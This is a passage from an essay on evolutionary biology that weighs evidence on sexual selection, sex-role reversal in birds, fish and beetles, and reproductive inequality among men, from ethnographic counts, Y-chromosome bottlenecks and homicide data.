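The evolutionary biologist Joan Roughgarden rejects sexual selection theory altogether. *Explaining sex* (Roughgarden 2025) proposes a theory of social selection, in which evolution depends on the number of offspring that animals successfully rear, and mating is often a small part of the process. In this theory, males and females negotiate a division of labour that suits local conditions, often by cooperating. Neither sex has a fixed role, and some roles recur in many species because the conditions that favour them are common.

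Roughgarden objects that the 2016 comparison shows only that species with conventional sex roles outnumber those with reversed ones, which biologists already knew. The bony fish in the sample showed no difference between male and female gradients, and the sample did not include monogamous birds such as albatrosses and penguins. She adds that another set of 66 species could give a different result, and that a gradient does not show whether males are eager to mate or females are choosy.

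She is right about the sample, because nobody chose the species at random and the average therefore describes the animals that biologists have studied rather than animals in general. But Janicke and colleagues suspect that their sample is biased in the opposite direction, because biologists find species with reversed sex roles especially interesting and study them disproportionately often. She is also right that a gradient measures what animals gain from mates, not how they behave.

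Roughgarden's remark that conventional roles are already known to be more common is less damaging than she supposes, because that pattern is what needs explaining. Social selection theory attributes the pattern to common local conditions, but it must also explain why those conditions so often lead males to compete. The difference in gamete size provides a reason, even if parental care and ecology can outweigh it. Roughgarden writes that whether social selection is true "awaits further empirical inquiry".

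Other critics attribute the differences between the sexes to chance. Hoquet and colleagues note that, according to earlier reanalyses, random mating could have produced variances like those Bateman reported. *A male-biased sex ratio increases the opportunity for precopulatory sexual selection* reports a more direct test, from an experiment that varied the sex ratio. The researchers watched the matings in 82 groups of eight flies over three days, then reassigned each group's matings at random 10,000 times by computer. They concluded that chance may explain why male success varied more in groups with extra males. Sexual selection in the experiment was still stronger in males than in females.

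It is also hard to explain by chance alone why the sexes look and behave differently. In the 2016 comparison, males tended to have more elaborate weapons, colours or displays than females in species where selection was more strongly biased towards males. The relationship is loose, since such differences accounted for only 14% to 22% of the variation in the three measures. But if mating success depended only on luck, no inherited trait would give an advantage, so luck could not have produced these differences.

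Janicke, Arnqvist and colleagues answered Bateman's critics in *Biological Sex Is Binary and Rooted in Anisogamy* (July 2026). They argue that his theory does not depend on one set of data, and that repetitions designed to avoid his mistakes consistently support all his conclusions. "All" is too strong, because few females in the 2023 redesign mated more than once, so it could not properly test how much females gain from additional mates. For evidence from other species, they still rely on the 2016 comparison. They also accept that females commonly benefit from having several partners and that changes in the environment can alter sex roles within a species.

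The papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. The measurements support a modest average bias towards stronger sexual selection in males, with many exceptions. The average is also a weak guide to any particular species. Parental care predicted the difference in gradients better than differences in ornaments and weapons did, but it still left about two thirds of the variation unexplained.

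## Species in which females compete for males

Trivers predicted that females would compete for males where males invest more in the young, and biologists have tested this in birds, fish and insects. They call a species sex-role reversed when its females compete for mates more intensely than its males do.

Species in which females compete for males are rare. In some birds, a female mates with several males in a season and leaves each one a clutch to look after, a system called classical polyandry. These birds make up much less than 1% of all bird species, according to *Brood success of sex-role-reversed pheasant-tailed jacanas* (Lee, Kuo and colleagues, 2024).

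### Jacanas

Jacanas are tropical wading birds. In most jacana species, a female defends a territory that covers the smaller territories of her males, and the males incubate the eggs and look after the chicks. In northern jacanas, females are larger than males and have more developed weapons (wing spurs), as McLaughlin, Brock and colleagues (2023) describe in *Multivariate Models of Animal Sex*. Contests over territory largely decide which birds mate, because larger birds win territories and the losers, known as floaters, do not breed. Females of some polyandrous shorebirds have larger spurs than males and use them to fight each other, according to *Social competition and selection in males and females*.

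Kuo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sexually Different Parental Inputs in Pheasant-tailed Jacanas*, watched another species for about 1,100 hours in a reserve in southern Taiwan. Males spent about 40% of the daytime on their eggs, and females almost none. The average female held a territory of 0.32 hectares and the average male 0.14, always inside his mate's territory. But females were no more combative by time spent threatening or fighting other birds, which was only about 2% for both sexes, with no significant difference. Time spent fighting is a poor guide to how much winning matters, though, since neighbours that recognise an owner may seldom challenge her.

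Lee and colleagues followed 305 clutches in the same reserve over three breeding seasons. Females with one male raised an average of 1.26 fledglings, females with two raised 2.23, and females with three or more raised 5.43. The number of males cannot explain the whole increase, because females with three or more also began laying about 24 days earlier than females with one, at a time of year when clutches did better. Each of their clutches produced about 1.0 fledgling instead of 0.66. At the lower rate, their average of 5.4 clutches would have produced about 3.6 fledglings.

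Lee and colleagues also predicted that reproductive success would vary more among females than among males, and concluded that it did. Squaring the coefficients of variation they report gives the opportunity for selection, *I*.

| Output per breeding bird | Female average | Male average | *I*, females | *I*, males |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clutches | 3.39 | 1.88 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Eggs | 11.44 | 6.29 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
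| Hatchlings | 3.99 | 2.20 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Fledglings | 2.43 | 1.34 | 1.26 | 1.32 |

Relative to their averages, females varied slightly more than males in clutches, eggs and hatchlings, and slightly less in fledglings. Females had higher averages because the reserve had 1.7 to 1.9 breeding males for every breeding female. The sexes differed more clearly in number of mates, as a female had one to four males in a season, while each male's territory lay within a single female's.

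The near-equality in the table is provisional. The figures cover only birds that bred, so any females that failed to win a territory are missing, although breeding birds made up most of the jacanas in the reserve. The figures are also not based on genetic tests of parentage, so those for males are less certain than those for females. In wattled jacanas, a South American species, 17% to 29% of chicks have a father other than the male that looks after them.

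### Pipefish and seed beetles

In many pipefish, which are relatives of seahorses, the male carries the eggs in a pouch until they hatch. *The effect of parental age on the quantity and quality of offspring* explains why female broad-nosed pipefish compete for males. On average, a female produces more eggs than a male can carry, so pouch space is scarce, and males choose larger and more attractive females.

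Limited space in a male's pouch can reverse the Bateman gradient. Suppose each pouch holds 50 eggs and a female makes 120. She has 50 young with one male, 100 with two and 120 with three. A male who mates with three females still has only 50. In 2000, Jones and colleagues used genetic tests to identify the parents of young pipefish and found that the gradient was steeper in females. According to *The logic of conventional and reversed Bateman gradients*, pipefish and seahorses are still the best-studied exceptions to the usual pattern.

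Males can also invest without caring for young. In seed beetles of the genus *Megabruchidius*, a male transfers a nutritious ejaculate of about 7% of his body weight, and females of one species lay about ten more eggs for each additional mating. Females search for males and court them, and the males often refuse. In the related genus *Callosobruchus*, males search for females, who resist mating.

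In *Homage to Bateman*, Fritzsche and Arnqvist (2013) compared two species from each genus. They put five males and five females in a dish for four hours a day over five days, recorded every mating and counted the offspring. To measure male success, they sterilised four of the five males with radiation, so that the fifth fathered all the offspring in that dish.

Bateman gradients were steeper in the role-reversed species, as the theory predicts for females. But across the four species, male gradients were steeper than female ones, and males of the role-reversed species had the steepest gradients. Fritzsche and Arnqvist explain that food from males can steepen the gradients of both sexes. A well-fed female lays more eggs, and the male who fed her can fertilise some of them. The male gradient would be shallower than the female gradient only if each mating greatly reduced a male's ability to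 fertilise eggs at the next. Unlimited food in the laboratory may have weakened this effect.

Mating shortens the lives of *Megabruchidius* males, which could explain why they refuse it, and the gradient leaves out some of that harm. The experiment supports the link between male investment and stronger sexual selection on females, but it also shows that females can court males without having the steeper gradient. It compared only two genera, so other differences between them could have contributed to the result. The females that court males do so by presenting two red hollows on the abdomen that seem to release scent, and competing in this way need not involve rank.

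### Hormones in females that compete

A high level of testosterone does not appear to determine which sex competes for mates. Field studies of role-reversed birds, in which females compete for males, have consistently found higher levels in males than in females. The one exception, a study of captive barred buttonquail, found equally low levels in both sexes.

Females of role-reversed species might still have more testosterone than females of related species. Comparisons across many bird species have found no such pattern, but measurements from different laboratories are hard to compare. When 19 laboratories measured the same hormone samples, differences between laboratories accounted for 80% of the variation in the results. *Androgen-armoured amazons* (Goymann, 2023) avoids this problem by comparing two closely related species measured in one laboratory.

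Black coucals and white-browed coucals are members of the cuckoo family that raise their own young, and they live side by side in a Tanzanian grassland. Female black coucals are 70% larger than males, sing, defend large territories and have up to five males at once, and each male raises his brood alone. White-browed coucals are monogamous, and both parents care for the young. Female black coucals had about 250 picograms of testosterone per millilitre of blood plasma, compared with about 120 in female white-browed coucals. Testosterone did not differ between the males of the two species, so a male does not seem to need low testosterone to take over care of the young. Even male black coucals that were incubating or feeding chicks had substantially more testosterone than the females.

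The extra testosterone in female black coucals may be a cause of their behaviour or a result of it. In an earlier experiment, simulated intrusions by a rival did not raise it, so fighting is unlikely to be the source. Goymann suggests that frequent mating might raise it instead. Females may also respond more strongly to testosterone, because one brain region involved in aggression has more receptors for it in females than in males. There is better experimental evidence that another hormone, progesterone, affects aggression. Progesterone fell in females during simulated intrusions, and implants that raised it made females less aggressive in defending their territories.

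*Sex differences in testosterone and hematocrit levels reflect mating system differences* (Krietsch, Goymann and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison between two shorebirds in Arctic Alaska. Female red phalaropes compete for males, and the males provide all the parental care. In pectoral sandpipers these roles are reversed. Female phalaropes averaged 0.4 nanograms of testosterone per millilitre and female sandpipers 0.2, but individuals varied so much that the difference was not quite statistically significant (*P* = 0.06). In a smaller set of females given a hormone injection to stimulate testosterone production, levels did not differ between the two species before or after the injection.

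Male sandpipers had about twice as much testosterone as male phalaropes, although males of the two coucal species had not differed. The comparison species may explain this, since male pectoral sandpipers compete to mate with several females, while male white-browed coucals live in pairs. The proportion of red cells in the blood, which affects how much oxygen it carries, matched the competitive roles more closely. It was higher in male sandpipers than in females (59.0% against 53.8%) and higher in female phalaropes than in males (54.2% against 52.8%).

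These two comparisons are too few to establish that role reversal raises testosterone in females. They are better evidence that the level of testosterone in the blood does not determine which sex competes more, since male phalaropes had six times as much as the females that competed for them.

### When male care does not reverse the roles

In about half of the fish species with parental care, only the father cares for the young, according to *Parental fasting effects on offspring immune gene expression*. Males in some of these species still compete for females. A male guarding a nest can often accept eggs from several females, whereas a male pipefish with a full pouch cannot. Male care therefore makes males scarce as mates only if caring for one brood keeps them from taking on another.

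Which sex competes for mates also depends on the number of adults of each sex. Suppose a male spends 60 days on a brood and a female needs ten days to produce her next clutch. With equal numbers of males and females, most females are waiting for a male at any moment. But if there were more than six males for every female, males would have to wait for females, even though males did all the caring.

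Predators can have a similar effect, because a male who loses his eggs early is soon ready to mate again. In some jacana species, predators have destroyed 80% to 90% of clutches before they hatched. In Taiwan, however, Lee and colleagues found only a weak correlation between clutch losses and polyandry, and concluded that the supply of males probably did little to limit how many mates a female had.

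Sex roles can change within a season. Female black coucals almost never feed their chicks. Goymann's project, which began in 2001, had recorded only three that did, all at the end of the season, when no males were left to start new clutches. Polyandry can also be rarer than a small sample suggests. In two early studies of red phalaropes, four of nine females in one and three of six in the other laid clutches for more than one male. A later study of 162 females found only 11 (7%) that did, although others may have laid another clutch outside the study area. Populations of the same species can also differ. *Reduced sexual size dimorphism in a pipefish population* (Cunha, Macedo and colleagues, 2019) describes pipefish whose males do not prefer larger females and whose sexes differ less in size.

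It is also unclear how role reversal began. One suggestion is that males stayed with the eggs because they had little chance of finding another mate, which left females free to look for more males. Another, which may also be right, is that food mattered because a female that can produce eggs quickly has more to gain from an additional male. In Long and Weissing's simulations, the division of care evolved before competition, but observations of living birds cannot establish that they evolved in that order in jacanas or coucals.

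### Is "reversal" the right word?

McLaughlin and colleagues object to the term "sex-role reversed" because it implies that male competition and female care are the norm and that other species are the opposite. They point out that only some traits are reversed in northern jacanas. Females are larger and better armed than males, but they have less testosterone than courting males and about as much as males caring for young. Males also compete for territories, and biologists know almost nothing about whether males choose among females.

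This is a good reason not to assume that a female jacana is like a stag in every way except that she produces eggs. It is a weaker objection to using the term only for species in which females compete more intensely for mates than males do. McLaughlin and colleagues go further and argue that biologists should treat sex as a collection of traits that need not divide animals into two groups. However, testing Trivers's prediction requires a definition of the sexes that does not depend on how they behave. Biologists can say that female jacanas compete for mates only because they identify the females by their eggs.

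Female jacanas compete for males, so if jacanas could reason about AI, they might well associate ambition with females and hope that their machines would develop along male lines. Being male therefore does not in itself make an animal compete for mates, and a theory that traces dominance to maleness cannot explain jacanas and similar species. These species do not refute the premise that competition among males produced the human drive for dominance, because that premise concerns our own ancestors.

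These species also do not show that dominance can evolve without competition for mates. A female jacana that wins a territory gains access to males but also to food, and the females in Taiwan spent about half of the daytime foraging. Red phalaropes provide a clearer test because their females do not defend territories and compete directly for males.

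## Unequal reproduction among men, past and present

If the human drive for dominance came from men competing for mates, some men must have had many more children than others, and part of their advantage must have come from winning mates. Anthropologists can check this by counting children in living and historical societies. Geneticists have tried to reconstruct the more distant past from the DNA of people alive today. Their results led to the popular claim that 17 women once reproduced for every man who did.

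### Men compared with other male mammals

Reproductive skew is the inequality in reproduction among individuals of one sex in a population. In *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals*, Ross, Hooper and colleagues (2023) measured it from records of 80,223 people in 90 societies, including foragers, herders and farmers, and compared the results with those for 49 other mammal species.

Their measure was the multinomial index, *M*, which Ross, Jaeggi and colleagues (2020) had introduced in *The multinomial index*. It adjusts the opportunity for selection, *I*, in two ways. First, it compares each person's number of children with the number expected for the time that person has had to reproduce, so that a man of 25 is not rated as less successful than a man of 60 just because he is younger. It then subtracts the inequality that chance alone would produce. In the earlier example of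 five males with 0, 0, 4, 6 and 10 young, *I* was 0.90. If a lottery had assigned the same twenty young, *I* would have averaged 0.20, so *M* is 0.70. The five females, with four young each, have an *M* of −0.20, because a lottery would have distributed the young less equally.

Average reproductive skew was lower among men than among males of other mammals or of the 12 other primates in the sample. Skew among women was about the same as among other female mammals. The sex difference in skew was therefore unusually small in humans, though still within the mammalian range.

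Laws against polygyny, the marriage of one man to several wives, cannot fully explain the low reproductive skew among men. Ross and colleagues compared the 14 societies in which polygyny was common with 41 polygynous mammals, and male skew was still 0.59 lower in the humans (89% credible range 0.32 to 0.87). This difference is on a square-root scale, which they used because a few species have extreme values. The five males in the example score 0.84 on that scale, and a drop of 0.59 would leave them at 0.25, equivalent to an *M* of 0.06. Female skew was 0.20 higher in the polygynous societies than in the mammals, but the uncertainty range just included zero.

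More than 80% of human societies allow polygyny, but only 34% have more than a fifth of men married to several wives at once. About 14% of married men among foragers have more than one wife. Ross and colleagues suggest that men gain less from extra wives when children depend on what their father provides. A father can pass good genes to every child, but he has to divide his land, cattle and time among them. A second wife then brings him fewer surviving children than the first did, and a woman has less reason to marry a man who already has a wife. Men tend to marry fewer wives than their wealth would seem to allow, which fits this explanation. However, the same reasoning predicted that reproduction would be more unequal among women than among other female mammals, and on average it was not.

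Imposing monogamy also made less difference to male reproductive skew than expected. In the 43 societies whose norms or laws allowed only one spouse at a time, male skew was not significantly lower than where polygyny was common. The gap between male and female skew was 0.13 smaller on the square-root scale, but greater inequality among women contributed at least as much to this as lower inequality among men. Under monogamy, only one wife's children can benefit from a rich man's land, and women with poorer husbands have to manage with what those husbands have. These marriage categories are crude, though, and in 19 societies with better marriage records, male skew rose with the proportion of women who had co-wives.

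Most of the human data come from people's own reports of their children, so some of the recorded fathers are wrong. Researchers who have looked closely have usually found that fewer than 10% of children have a father other than the recorded one, but there are exceptions. Reproduction among men could be more unequal than the reports suggest if a few men secretly fathered children in many households, or less unequal if the wives of polygynous men had children with other men.

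### The range among societies

The 90 societies vary a good deal around their average. *Bateman's principles and human sex roles* (Brown, Laland and Borgerhoff Mulder, 2009) compiles figures on the number of children men and women had in 18 populations, seven of which appear below. The ratio of *I* in the last column follows from the paper's averages and variances.

| Population | Marriage system | Variance, men | Variance, women | Ratio of variances | Ratio of *I* |
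|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 1745–1900 | Monogamy | 6.0 | 7.6 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Pitcairn Island | Monogamy | 23.6 | 23.2 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Pimbwe, Tanzania | Serial monogamy | 9.0 | 7.3 | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | Polygyny | 9.8 | 5.1 | 1.93 | 1.35 |
| Yanomamo, Venezuela | Polygyny | 10.1 | 4.4 | 2.30 | 1.94 |
| Ache, Paraguay | Serial monogamy | 15.1 | 3.6 | 4.22 | 6.23 |
| Dogon, Mali | Polygyny | 10.7 | 2.3 | 4.75 | 1.28 |

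Men's reproductive success varied significantly more than women's in the nine polygynous populations combined, but not in the six monogamous ones. The highest ratios of male to female variance come from very small samples. The Dogon sample had 44 men, who averaged 6.1 children, and 48 women, who averaged 3.2. Since every child has one father and one mother, those averages cannot both hold for a closed population with similar numbers of men and women. Using *I*, which allows for the difference in averages, lowers the Dogon ratio from 4.75 to about 1.3. It raises the Ache ratio to about 6, because the Ache women in the sample averaged more children than the men.

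Samples of this kind are unlikely to include a king. The anthropologist Laura Betzig argued that despots used their power to acquire large harems. *Bateman's Principles and the Study of Evolutionary Demography* (Borgerhoff Mulder, 2024) cites her work as evidence that men's reproduction varied more than women's in complex states too. A ruler's effect on the overall variance depends on how many men he rules. One man with 500 children in a kingdom of 5,000 men adds about 50 to the variance, twice the variance among men in any of the 18 populations. In a kingdom of a million men, he adds about 0.25.

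Rulers with harems are good evidence that men could use power to have more children, but they tell us little about what ordinary men gained from rank. Ross and colleagues think that past research may have overestimated reproductive inequality in our species. They cite a study of 33 nonindustrial societies, which found that men's status was linked to reproductive success much less strongly than in many other primates. A weak link can still drive evolution if it lasts for enough generations, but it gives less support to a theory that treats men as typical primate alphas.

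### What another partner adds

A man may have many children because he had several wives, because he married one fertile woman early, or because more of his children survived. Bateman gradients help to separate these possibilities. Borgerhoff Mulder reviews studies of nineteenth-century Utah, eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finns and Sami herders, and the twentieth-century United States. In each population, having more partners was clearly associated with having more children for men but not for women. Some men in Utah had several wives at once, while men in the other populations remarried after a death or divorce. Men who remarry often choose a much younger wife, which gives them more years to have children.

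The Pimbwe of Tanzania show nearly the opposite pattern. Women who married three or more times had more surviving children than other women, whereas men who did so tended to have fewer. Borgerhoff Mulder suggests that these men may have been unable to keep a wife for long. Among the Hadza, a foraging people in the same country, men who spent most of their adult lives married had the most surviving children, however many wives they had. Brown and colleagues describe a study of British men in which the wealthy had more children than the poor but were no more likely to have had several wives.

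The largest study, *A matter of time* (Andersson, Jalovaara and colleagues, 2023), used Finnish national registers to follow 219,086 people born between 1969 and 1972, and counted every partner they had lived with, married or not, between the ages of 18 and 46. The number of partners was more strongly associated with the number of children for men than for women, as Bateman's third principle predicts. One standard deviation more partners went with 0.157 standard deviations more children for men and 0.061 for women.

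Most of this effect came from the 8% of people who had never lived with a partner. Among everyone else, people with more partners had fewer children, except in the poorest quarter of men, where those who had lived with five or more partners had almost half a child more than those who had lived with one. In the richest quarter, men and women with five or more partners had about half a child fewer. Once Andersson and colleagues adjusted for the total number of years spent with a partner, the number of partners was no longer linked to the number of children.

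Contraception and easy divorce make modern Finland a doubtful model of the conditions in which human motives evolved. But the Finnish, Hadza and Pimbwe results all suggest that many men gain more by finding and keeping one partner than by having several. This is still competition for mates, since a man who never finds a wife usually leaves no children. Such competition would favour rank-seeking if women or their parents prefer high-ranking men, but it would also favour being a reliable husband, and the gradient cannot separate these two effects.

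### Reading men's and women's histories from DNA

Fathers pass the Y chromosome to their sons. Mothers pass mitochondrial DNA, a small set of genes outside the cell nucleus, to all their children, but only daughters pass it on. Researchers can therefore trace descent through men and through women separately. Both kinds of DNA pick up mutations over time, so the number of differences between two men's Y chromosomes indicates how long ago their most recent common ancestor in the male line lived. If few male lines survived from some period, many of today's lines will trace back to common ancestors who lived then.

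Geneticists summarise such patterns as an effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic diversity as fast as the real one. In the idealised population, everyone has the same chance of leaving offspring. The effective size can be far smaller than the number of people alive.

In 2015 Karmin and colleagues compared mitochondrial and Y-chromosome DNA from living people in many parts of the world. The female effective population size had grown steadily, while the male effective population size had fallen steeply after farming spread and then recovered. When the male size was at its lowest, the female size was about 17 times as large.

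Later papers give different sizes and dates for the fall. Zeng, Aw and Feldman (2018), in *Cultural hitchhiking and competition between patrilineal kin groups*, date it to 5,000 to 7,000 years ago in Africa, Europe and Asia, and say that male effective size dropped to about a twentieth of its earlier level. Guyon, Guez and colleagues (2024), in *Patrilineal segmentary systems provide a peaceful explanation for the post-Neolithic Y-chromosome bottleneck*, date it to around 3,000 to 5,000 years ago. From values read off one of Karmin's graphs, they estimate that male effective size fell by a factor of 2.4 in Siberia and 6.7 in Europe, and by 3.5 on average. On these estimates, much of the 17-fold gap between female and male effective size must come from growth in the female figure. The dates also depend on the assumed mutation rate of the Y chromosome, and a slightly higher rate makes the European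 and Near Eastern falls more recent.

### Did 17 women reproduce for every man?

Suppose a population of constant size has *N* men, who average one surviving son each, and let *V* be the variance in their number of surviving sons. The chance that two boys picked at random have the same father is then about *V*/*N*. Male effective size is the inverse of this chance, *N*/*V*. The popular version instead treats effective size as a count of parents. If luck alone decides who has sons, *V* is about 1 and the effective size is about the number of men. The same formula applies to women and their daughters, so with equal numbers of men and women, a 17-fold gap in effective size requires a variance among men about 17 times that among women.

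The popular reading implies such a variance. If only one man in 17 had any surviving sons, and those men averaged 17 each, then *V* would be 17. But each of these men would also have about 17 daughters, so about 34 of his children would live to adulthood. This would have to happen generation after generation. Zeng and colleagues put the length of the bottleneck at about 1,500 years, or 60 generations.

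No known society comes close to a ratio of 17 to 1. The largest ratio in the survey of 18 populations, on either measure, was about 6. It would be lower if sons and daughters were counted separately, because chance decides the sex of each child and adds the same kind of variation for both parents. Guyon and colleagues also simulated a population modelled on the Kipsigis of Kenya, among whom 83% of women have co-wives and some men have as many as 12 wives, and found that male effective size fell only about fourfold. Zeng and colleagues likewise reject a literal ratio of 17 to 1 because it is far outside anything in the ethnographic record.

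However, the formula assumes that the sons of successful men do no better than other men's sons. If success runs in families, small advantages accumulate. Suppose men in one lineage average 1.14 surviving sons and men in another average 0.86. This difference adds only about 0.02 to the variance in each generation, but after 20 generations the first lineage is nearly 14 times its original size and the second has shrunk to a twentieth. Most male lines can therefore disappear without any man having an unusual number of wives or children.

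### Feuding clans or splitting clans

Both main explanations of the bottleneck rely on patrilineal descent groups, in which people belong to their father's clan. Men in such a group share a recent male ancestor and so have nearly the same Y chromosome, while wives come from other groups and bring varied mitochondrial DNA. When a clan dies out, its Y chromosome may disappear too.

Zeng and colleagues propose that fighting wiped out clans. In one set of simulations, 100 groups of 100 men competed for 60 generations, and small groups lost a larger share of their men than big ones. Although the model restored the male population to its original size after each round of deaths, Y-chromosome diversity still collapsed if each group began with its own Y-chromosome types. Diversity hardly changed if the types were spread evenly among the groups.

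Their explanation also accounts for when the bottleneck ended. Male diversity recovered at about the time states and aristocracies arose, whereas the bottleneck should have deepened then if inequality in wealth and wives had caused it. Zeng and colleagues attribute the recovery to rulers suppressing feuds between clans. They also point to burials of the Bell Beaker culture from Iberia to Hungary, where 81% of the men sampled belonged to a single branch of the Y-chromosome tree. The burials fit a society organised around male descent, but they do not show how the other lineages disappeared.

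Guyon and colleagues doubt that violence is necessary, because in Zeng's model at least 15% of men are killed in every generation, which is among the highest rates known from any period. In their own simulations, 1,500 people lived in five villages, and a clan split in two when it grew past a certain size. It could split at random or along family lines, with brothers and close cousins staying together. Some clans also grew faster than others and passed part of this advantage to the clans that split from them.

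| Simulated population | Fall in male effective size | Largest female-to-male ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No clans | None | 1.3 |
| Random splits, violence | 1.1-fold | 2.1 |
| Splits along family lines, violence | 2.0-fold | 4.1 |
| Splits along family lines, unequal growth, no violence | 2.8-fold | 7.6 |
| The same, with violence | 3.1-fold | 8.7 |
| Splits along family lines, unequal growth, no violence, after 100 generations without clans | 2.7- to 2.9-fold | 18 to 20 |

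These figures come from the same type of statistical method that Karmin and colleagues used. The last row undermines the popular reading, because the female effective size reached 18 to 20 times the male one in a simulated population with about as many men as women, where no man had more than one wife. The male effective size had fallen less than threefold, but the female one was already high because the population had been growing for many generations.

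The peaceful explanation also has problems. To make the bottleneck end early enough, Guyon and colleagues had to assume that the clans later broke up or became more equal. Only 14% of recorded patrilineal societies split in the way the model needs. The effect is also weaker if even 2% of men move between villages each generation. Guyon and colleagues took their growth rates from studies of clans in which warfare was not mentioned, but those clans may still have fought. They accept that fighting may have sped up the loss. In their simulations, fighting acted faster than unequal growth, so DNA from successive periods at the same burial site might show which mattered more.

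Either way, the bottleneck is weak evidence about competition between individual men for mates. In Zeng's model, men died because their clan was small, while in Guyon's, some clans grew faster, either because their men found wives more easily or because more of their children survived. Burials from Neolithic and Bronze Age Europe have mostly yielded few half-siblings, which suggests that polygyny was uncommon there. The bottleneck also dates back only 5,000 years, or about 200 generations, and dominance seeking is presumably much older, since it is found in foragers as well as farmers.

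### The lineage attributed to Genghis Khan

The best-known example of one man's supposed reproductive success comes from a 2003 study by Zerjal and colleagues. They found closely related Y chromosomes in about 8% of men across a large region of Asia, or roughly 0.5% of men worldwide, and estimated that the lineage arose in Mongolia about a thousand years ago. They proposed that Genghis Khan and his male relatives spread it. Nobody could test this directly, because his tomb has never been found.

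Half a percent of the world's men was then about 16 million. For one man's male line to grow that large over the roughly 28 generations since Genghis Khan, each man in it must have had an average of about 1.8 surviving sons. If Genghis Khan himself had 100 sons, his descendants would still have needed an average of about 1.6. So even if the lineage is his, its size depends mainly on advantages such as land and office that his male descendants kept for centuries, and very little on his own harem. Zeng and colleagues similarly link the rapid growth of some Central Asian lineages in historical times to the political success of particular clans.

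Later work has made the link to Genghis Khan doubtful. In 2018 Wei and colleagues sequenced more of these Y chromosomes and dated their common ancestor to about 2,600 years ago, long before Genghis Khan was born. They concluded that the lineage had spread with Mongolic-speaking peoples in general, including ordinary Mongols. Over that longer period, an average of about 1.2 surviving sons per man would have been enough to make the lineage this common.

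## Young men, violence and risk

Reproduction is less unequal among men than among males of most other mammals, but a man can still end up with no wife and no children. In *Competitiveness, risk taking, and violence*, the psychologists Wilson and Daly (1985) argued that this prospect should make some men more willing to enter risky or violent contests. If sexual selection shaped this willingness, they reasoned, it should be greatest in the sex and age group whose reproductive success varied most during human evolution, and greater in individuals whose present circumstances point to reproductive failure. They expected young men to fit both predictions and called the pattern the young male syndrome.

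### Why a bad bet can be worth taking

A man with poor marriage prospects might gain from taking a risk that brings less wealth on average than a safe choice. Suppose he needs at least 10 units of wealth to marry. A safe job will bring him 6, while a cattle raid has a 40% chance of bringing him 12 and will otherwise bring him nothing. The raid averages only 4.8 units, but it gives him a 40% chance of marrying, and the job gives him none. A second man, whose job brings 11, can marry without raiding, and a raid would cut his chance from 100% to 40%.

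The poorer man would do better to keep the job if he could save and had a 60% chance of reaching 10 units by age 30. The men with most to gain from the raid are therefore those who have neither money nor much hope of getting it slowly.

Youth alone does not make it more worthwhile to risk death for a reputation. A reputation won at 20 lasts longer than one won at 45, but a man who dies at 20 also loses more years. If the gain and the loss both grow in proportion to the years remaining, age does not change whether the risk is worth taking. A peak in risk-taking in early adulthood then needs some further cause, such as being unmarried and untested in the eyes of rivals.

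The example is not specific to men either, since a woman who needed 10 units for a dowry would face the same choice. Wilson and Daly's theory attributes the sex difference to the greater inequality in men's reproductive success, which is modest in most of the populations that anthropologists have measured.

### Who kills whom

Wilson and Daly tested their hypothesis on homicides committed in Detroit in 1972. Farsang and Kocsor (2016) report in *The Young Male Syndrome Revisited* that both killers and victims were typically young, single men without jobs. Employment made no difference to the rate at which teenagers killed unrelated men, but at every later age unemployed men killed much more often than employed men. Married and single men killed at similar rates when very young, but at very different rates after 25.

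Married men may kill less often because marriage calms them, or because violent men are less likely to marry. Canadian figures support the first explanation, because widowed men killed at about the same rate as single men, and a man's violence is unlikely to have made him a widower unless he killed his wife. But the rate also fell with age among both married and unmarried men, so marriage cannot explain the whole decline with age.

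Many of these killings began as disputes over face. Wolfgang's 1958 study of homicides in Philadelphia attributed 37% of them to trivial altercations that started with an insult, a curse or a jostle. *Situational Factors in Disputes Leading to Criminal Violence* (1983) examined the records of 159 homicides and assaults that had led to imprisonment. They tended to begin with an attack on someone's identity, followed by failed attempts to influence the other person, then threats, and finally physical violence. The sample excluded violence committed during other crimes, such as robbery, so it shows how disputes escalate but not what share of all violence they cause.

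The difference between the sexes extends beyond American cities. In 2021 men made up 81% of homicide victims worldwide and 90% of suspects, according to *Fifty-two people lost their lives to homicide globally every hour in 2021*, by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). The youngest boys and girls die by homicide at about the same rate, and the gap opens as they grow up. UNODC estimates that 53.6 of every 100,000 men aged 15 to 29 in the Americas were victims that year, compared with a world average of 5.8 for people of all ages. Farsang and Kocsor cite an estimate that men killed men in 65% of homicides, men killed women in 22%, women killed men in 10%, and women killed women in 3%.

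Farsang and Kocsor then checked whether killers and victims elsewhere were as alike as they were in Detroit. Their data covered 377 victims in Hungary from 2011 to 2013 and 541 in Australia from 2008 to 2010. The table gives yearly rates per 100,000 men of each age.

| Age of men | Hungary, offenders | Hungary, victims | Australia, offenders | Australia, victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 6.4 | 0.6 | 5.8 | 2.3 |
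| 25–34 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 35–59 (Hungary), 35–49 (Australia) | 2.8 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 50–64 (Australia only) | – | – | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 60+ (Hungary), 65+ (Australia) | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

The hypothesis fits the offenders but not the victims. Hungarian men aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to kill and among the least likely to die by homicide. Only 43 of the 377 Hungarian victims were males aged 14 to 34, so fights between young men can explain at most 11% of the deaths. In Australia, they can explain at most about a quarter. Robbery is unlikely to explain the mismatch in Australia, where money was the apparent motive in only 6% of cases. Because young men tend to kill in groups and each member counts as an offender, the figures may slightly exaggerate the age difference between offenders and victims.

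Farsang and Kocsor point out that nearly all the evidence for deadly quarrels between young men comes from the United States, where guns are much easier to get. The same quarrel in Budapest might end only in bruises. This difference would not change the motive, but it would make American homicide records a poor guide to how often young men elsewhere kill in disputes over status.

### Everyday aggression and risk

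The sexes differ less in everyday aggression than in homicide. In 2004 the psychologist John Archer combined studies of aggression in real-world settings and found that males were more physically aggressive by roughly 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations, depending on the measure, but not angrier. In 2008 Card and colleagues combined 148 studies of children and adolescents. Boys scored about 0.6 standard deviations higher in direct aggression, such as hitting and threatening, while girls scored a negligible 0.06 higher in indirect aggression, such as spreading rumours or shutting someone out of a group.

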